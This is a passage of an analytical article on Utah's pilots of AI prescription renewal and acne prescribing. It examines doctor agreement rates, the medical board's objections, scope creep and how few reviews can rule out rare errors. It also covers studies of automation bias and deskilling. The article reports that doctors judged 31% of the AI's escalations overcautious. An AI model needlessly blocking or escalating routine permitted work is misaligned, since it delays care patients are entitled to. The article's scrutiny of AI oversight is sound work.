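| **AI passed the request to a doctor, who thought this appropriate** | 193 |
| **AI passed the request to a doctor, who thought this overcautious** | 87 |

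In Utah's AI prescribing pilot, the first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97%. When the first doctor objected, it was usually to request more information, such as a laboratory result. Doctors judged 31% of the escalations overcautious. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state regards overcaution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome".

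The 97% figure is inflated because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If the second doctor had also checked the approved renewals and objected to 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of renewals. The 91% figure is fairer, and it would fall well short of Legion's pass mark if the two pilots define agreement in the same way.

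Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews. They may have been careful, but their employer needs good results to reach the next phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and reports that the state has started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, confirms this, but the state has not yet published the findings.

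According to the slides, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring if the doctors judge renewals well, but two doctors can also agree because they lack the same information. The reviewers relied on what the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI missed that a patient's kidneys had deteriorated, the reviewer might not have known either. The American College of Physicians (2026) similarly argued in a letter to the medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety.

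The state's memorandum acknowledges the gap. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has collected, but not their blood pressure or test results, which matter most in chronic disease. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or arrange a free video appointment. It recommended only that the company encourage patients to accept one or the other, because about a fifth of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider and a requirement could exclude the people the pilot is meant to help. It also argued that ordinary renewals are often no better informed, since a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review.

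After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most measurements of them for later phases.

According to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch, and no move to phase two has been publicly reported since. The agreement was due to expire in October 2026 unless the state extended it.

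### The medical board's demand and Mello's warning

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions. Without this check, it said, patients who keep renewing may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

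The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that a doctor was approving every renewal, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. This is a good answer about phase one, but it does not settle whether the AI will be safe when doctors stop approving renewals in advance, which was the board's larger concern.

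Two weeks later, the policy office proposed several changes that supported the board's view that some renewals need more care. For example, the AI would have to ask about unusual bruising, recent surgery and new painkillers before renewing a blood thinner, and requests with worrying answers would go to a doctor. The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company could not be held liable for malpractice. The state now bars companies in its pilots from disclaiming liability so broadly. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

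Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a different concern, which Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, raised in *JAMA Health Forum*. In her view, there was little evidence before launch of how well the system performed. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Several of the study's researchers ran Doctronic, and treating urgent-care patients is a different task from renewing a long-standing prescription.

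Mello also warned of "scope creep". TechTarget explains that a vendor may be able to make large changes to an AI product after a health system has accepted it, with less scrutiny than the original received. Doctronic's proposal promises to update its safety settings regularly and feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, but the agreement does not require the company to restart its reviews after such a change. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious cases. That may be sensible, but the tuned system would be more likely to approve difficult requests than the one doctors had checked.

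### First prescriptions for acne

Utah's program expanded in October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three new pilots, covering acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because the AI diagnoses the patient and chooses a new drug.

Patients with acne pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer health questions and upload photographs of their face. The AI may prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. A wrong decision about acne is likely to do less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner, so acne is a reasonable place to begin.

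Utah is piloting an AI that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, as described in Vohnoutka's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Doctors will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and about the next 500 patients' afterwards, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement, and the AI must not have missed any case that its rules exclude. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to full review.

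These terms are stricter than Doctronic's original ones. The state also plans to send new proposals to outside evaluators. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported their role at the launch. But Mello's concern about scope applies here too. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company was exploring birth control and hoped eventually to treat patients as young as 13. The state's slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals.

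### What 250 reviews can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because a rare error may simply not have come up. If the rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually rule out an error rate if it would produce a result with no serious errors less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and n to 250 gives a p of about 0.012, or 1.2%. The reviews are therefore compatible with a serious error in up to about 1 in 84 renewals. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same rate.

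| Cases reviewed with no serious error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| **100** (Nolla's first stage) | 3.0%, or 1 in 34 |
| **250** (Doctronic's original first phase) | 1.2%, or 1 in 84 |
| **1,250** (Doctronic's original first two phases) | 0.24%, or 1 in 418 |
| **3,000** | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

At a rate of 1.2%, a system that handled 100,000 renewals a year would make 1,200 serious errors. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 reviews are too few to show that. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 reviewed cases with no serious errors, or about 4,700 if the doctors found one.

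Utah's change to the rule helps, because a clean record with antihistamines is weak evidence of safety with blood thinners. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each group gives the 1.2% limit for each group separately. But a group can still contain drugs with very different risks. Doctronic's list, for example, puts ibuprofen in the same pain and inflammation group as prednisone, a steroid that can be dangerous to stop suddenly.

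In phase three, doctors would be slow to find rare errors. If the AI issued 2,000 renewals a month and 1 in 1,000 contained a serious error, doctors checking a random 5% would find one about every ten months. Complaints and pharmacists' queries might reveal the problem sooner.

The AI should be compared with what would otherwise happen to the same patients, because doctors also renew drugs they should have stopped, and patients come to harm when they run out of medicine. However, the agreement does not provide for a comparison group.

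The calculation also assumes that the reviewing doctor notices every serious error. If doctors notice only half of them, 250 cases with no error found are compatible with an error rate of 2.4%, and ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 6,000 such cases.

### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

Several experiments suggest that doctors miss many of a machine's errors. The cause is often automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it.

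Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had chosen but presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%.

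Experience therefore helped, but the best group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the 80% figure above what the radiologists would have scored alone. But the system was wrong far more often than a good product would be, which might have made the radiologists more suspicious. People reviewing a system that is nearly always right could therefore be even less alert.

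A larger experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. Accuracy was 3 percentage points higher with a good model and 11 points lower with deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

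Some of the clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. With the biased models, these images often highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have been a warning. These clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9 points, and the small improvement over clinicians who didn't see the images could have been due to chance. US law partly relies on the idea that a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation will catch a bad one, and this result counts against it. A written reason might work better than a highlighted image, but that would need testing.

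Training doctors in the use of AI does not seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other doctors. The study was small, and doctors might be more careful with real patients, or less careful when they have a long queue of renewals to review.

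Utah could measure its reviewers in the same way. If it slipped 50 requests with known faults into the queue and the doctors caught 40, it would know that they miss about a fifth of such errors and could adjust the error rate. Doctors could also decide on a renewal before seeing the AI's recommendation. This would take longer, but their agreement would be much better evidence that the AI was right.

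### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

Review also depends on doctors keeping their skill at recognising mistakes. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined how well doctors performed without AI after they had begun to use it regularly.

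Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, and from then on the examination date determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share with at least one adenoma found |
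|---|---|---|
| **Before AI arrived** | 795 | 28.4% |
| **After AI arrived, without AI** | 648 | 22.4% |
| **After AI arrived, with AI** | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less attentive when they work without it.

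However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres' workload had risen from 795 examinations to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built up over thousands of examinations. The patients may also have differed in ways other than age and sex, such as the reason for their examination.

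The last row of the table strengthens these objections. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before AI was introduced. If doctors' reliance on AI had been the only change, one would expect examinations with AI to do at least as well as the old ones. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered both later figures. Loss of skill could also have lowered them, because AI can mark only what the camera shows, and the doctor still has to steer the camera into every fold of the bowel.

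The study is therefore a reason to test for loss of skill, but it is weak evidence of how large the loss is. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others not to, then test both groups without it. Loss of skill matters for any plan that relies on doctors as a backup, because if the AI handles the routine cases for several years, doctors will have had less practice by the time someone has to switch it off.

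### When AI alone does better than AI with a doctor

Adding a doctor can also make results worse than using the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors up to six difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, only slightly higher than the 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%.

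Part of the gap may be due to skill in prompting, because the researchers wrote a careful prompt for GPT-4 and the doctors wrote their own. The cases also came with the history and test results already organized. An AI system that treats patients directly, as Doctronic's does, has to obtain that information itself, so a high score on written cases does not show that it can safely work alone. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so doctors' corrections probably help even less on written cases like these.

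The pattern extends beyond this experiment. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

A doctor's review improves accuracy only if it corrects more decisions than it spoils. Suppose an AI system is right in 95 of 100 cases and a doctor overrules it in ten. Two of those ten decisions were wrong, and the doctor corrects both, but the other eight were right. The doctor has then fixed two of the system's five errors and introduced eight new ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 89%.

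In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) similarly found that seeing an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. This was partly because the radiologists gave its predictions too little weight. This underweighting is the opposite of automation bias, and both can occur in the same clinic if doctors trust the AI in the wrong cases. The researchers calculated that giving a case to either the AI or a radiologist would usually be better than having them share it.

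Utah's system already divides the work this way. The AI handles the simple renewals and passes on the rest. The results so far suggest that reviewing the simple ones often changes little. In about two-thirds of the cases where the first doctor wanted more information, the second doctor agreed with the AI. But counting right and wrong decisions gives every error equal weight. An unnecessary blood test delays a renewal by a few days, while an unsafe dose of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. Review of blood thinners could therefore be worth keeping even if most of the doctors' objections were needless, and review of antihistamines could end much sooner.

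To show that a system can work without a doctor, researchers need to test it without one and compare its decisions with judgments that the AI has not influenced. LumineticsCore's trial did both. For prescription renewals, independent doctors could examine a random sample of patients in person, with full records and fresh blood tests, and decide whether each should stay on the drug. This would cost much more than reading the AI's notes, but it could find patients whom both the AI and its reviewers had wrongly cleared.
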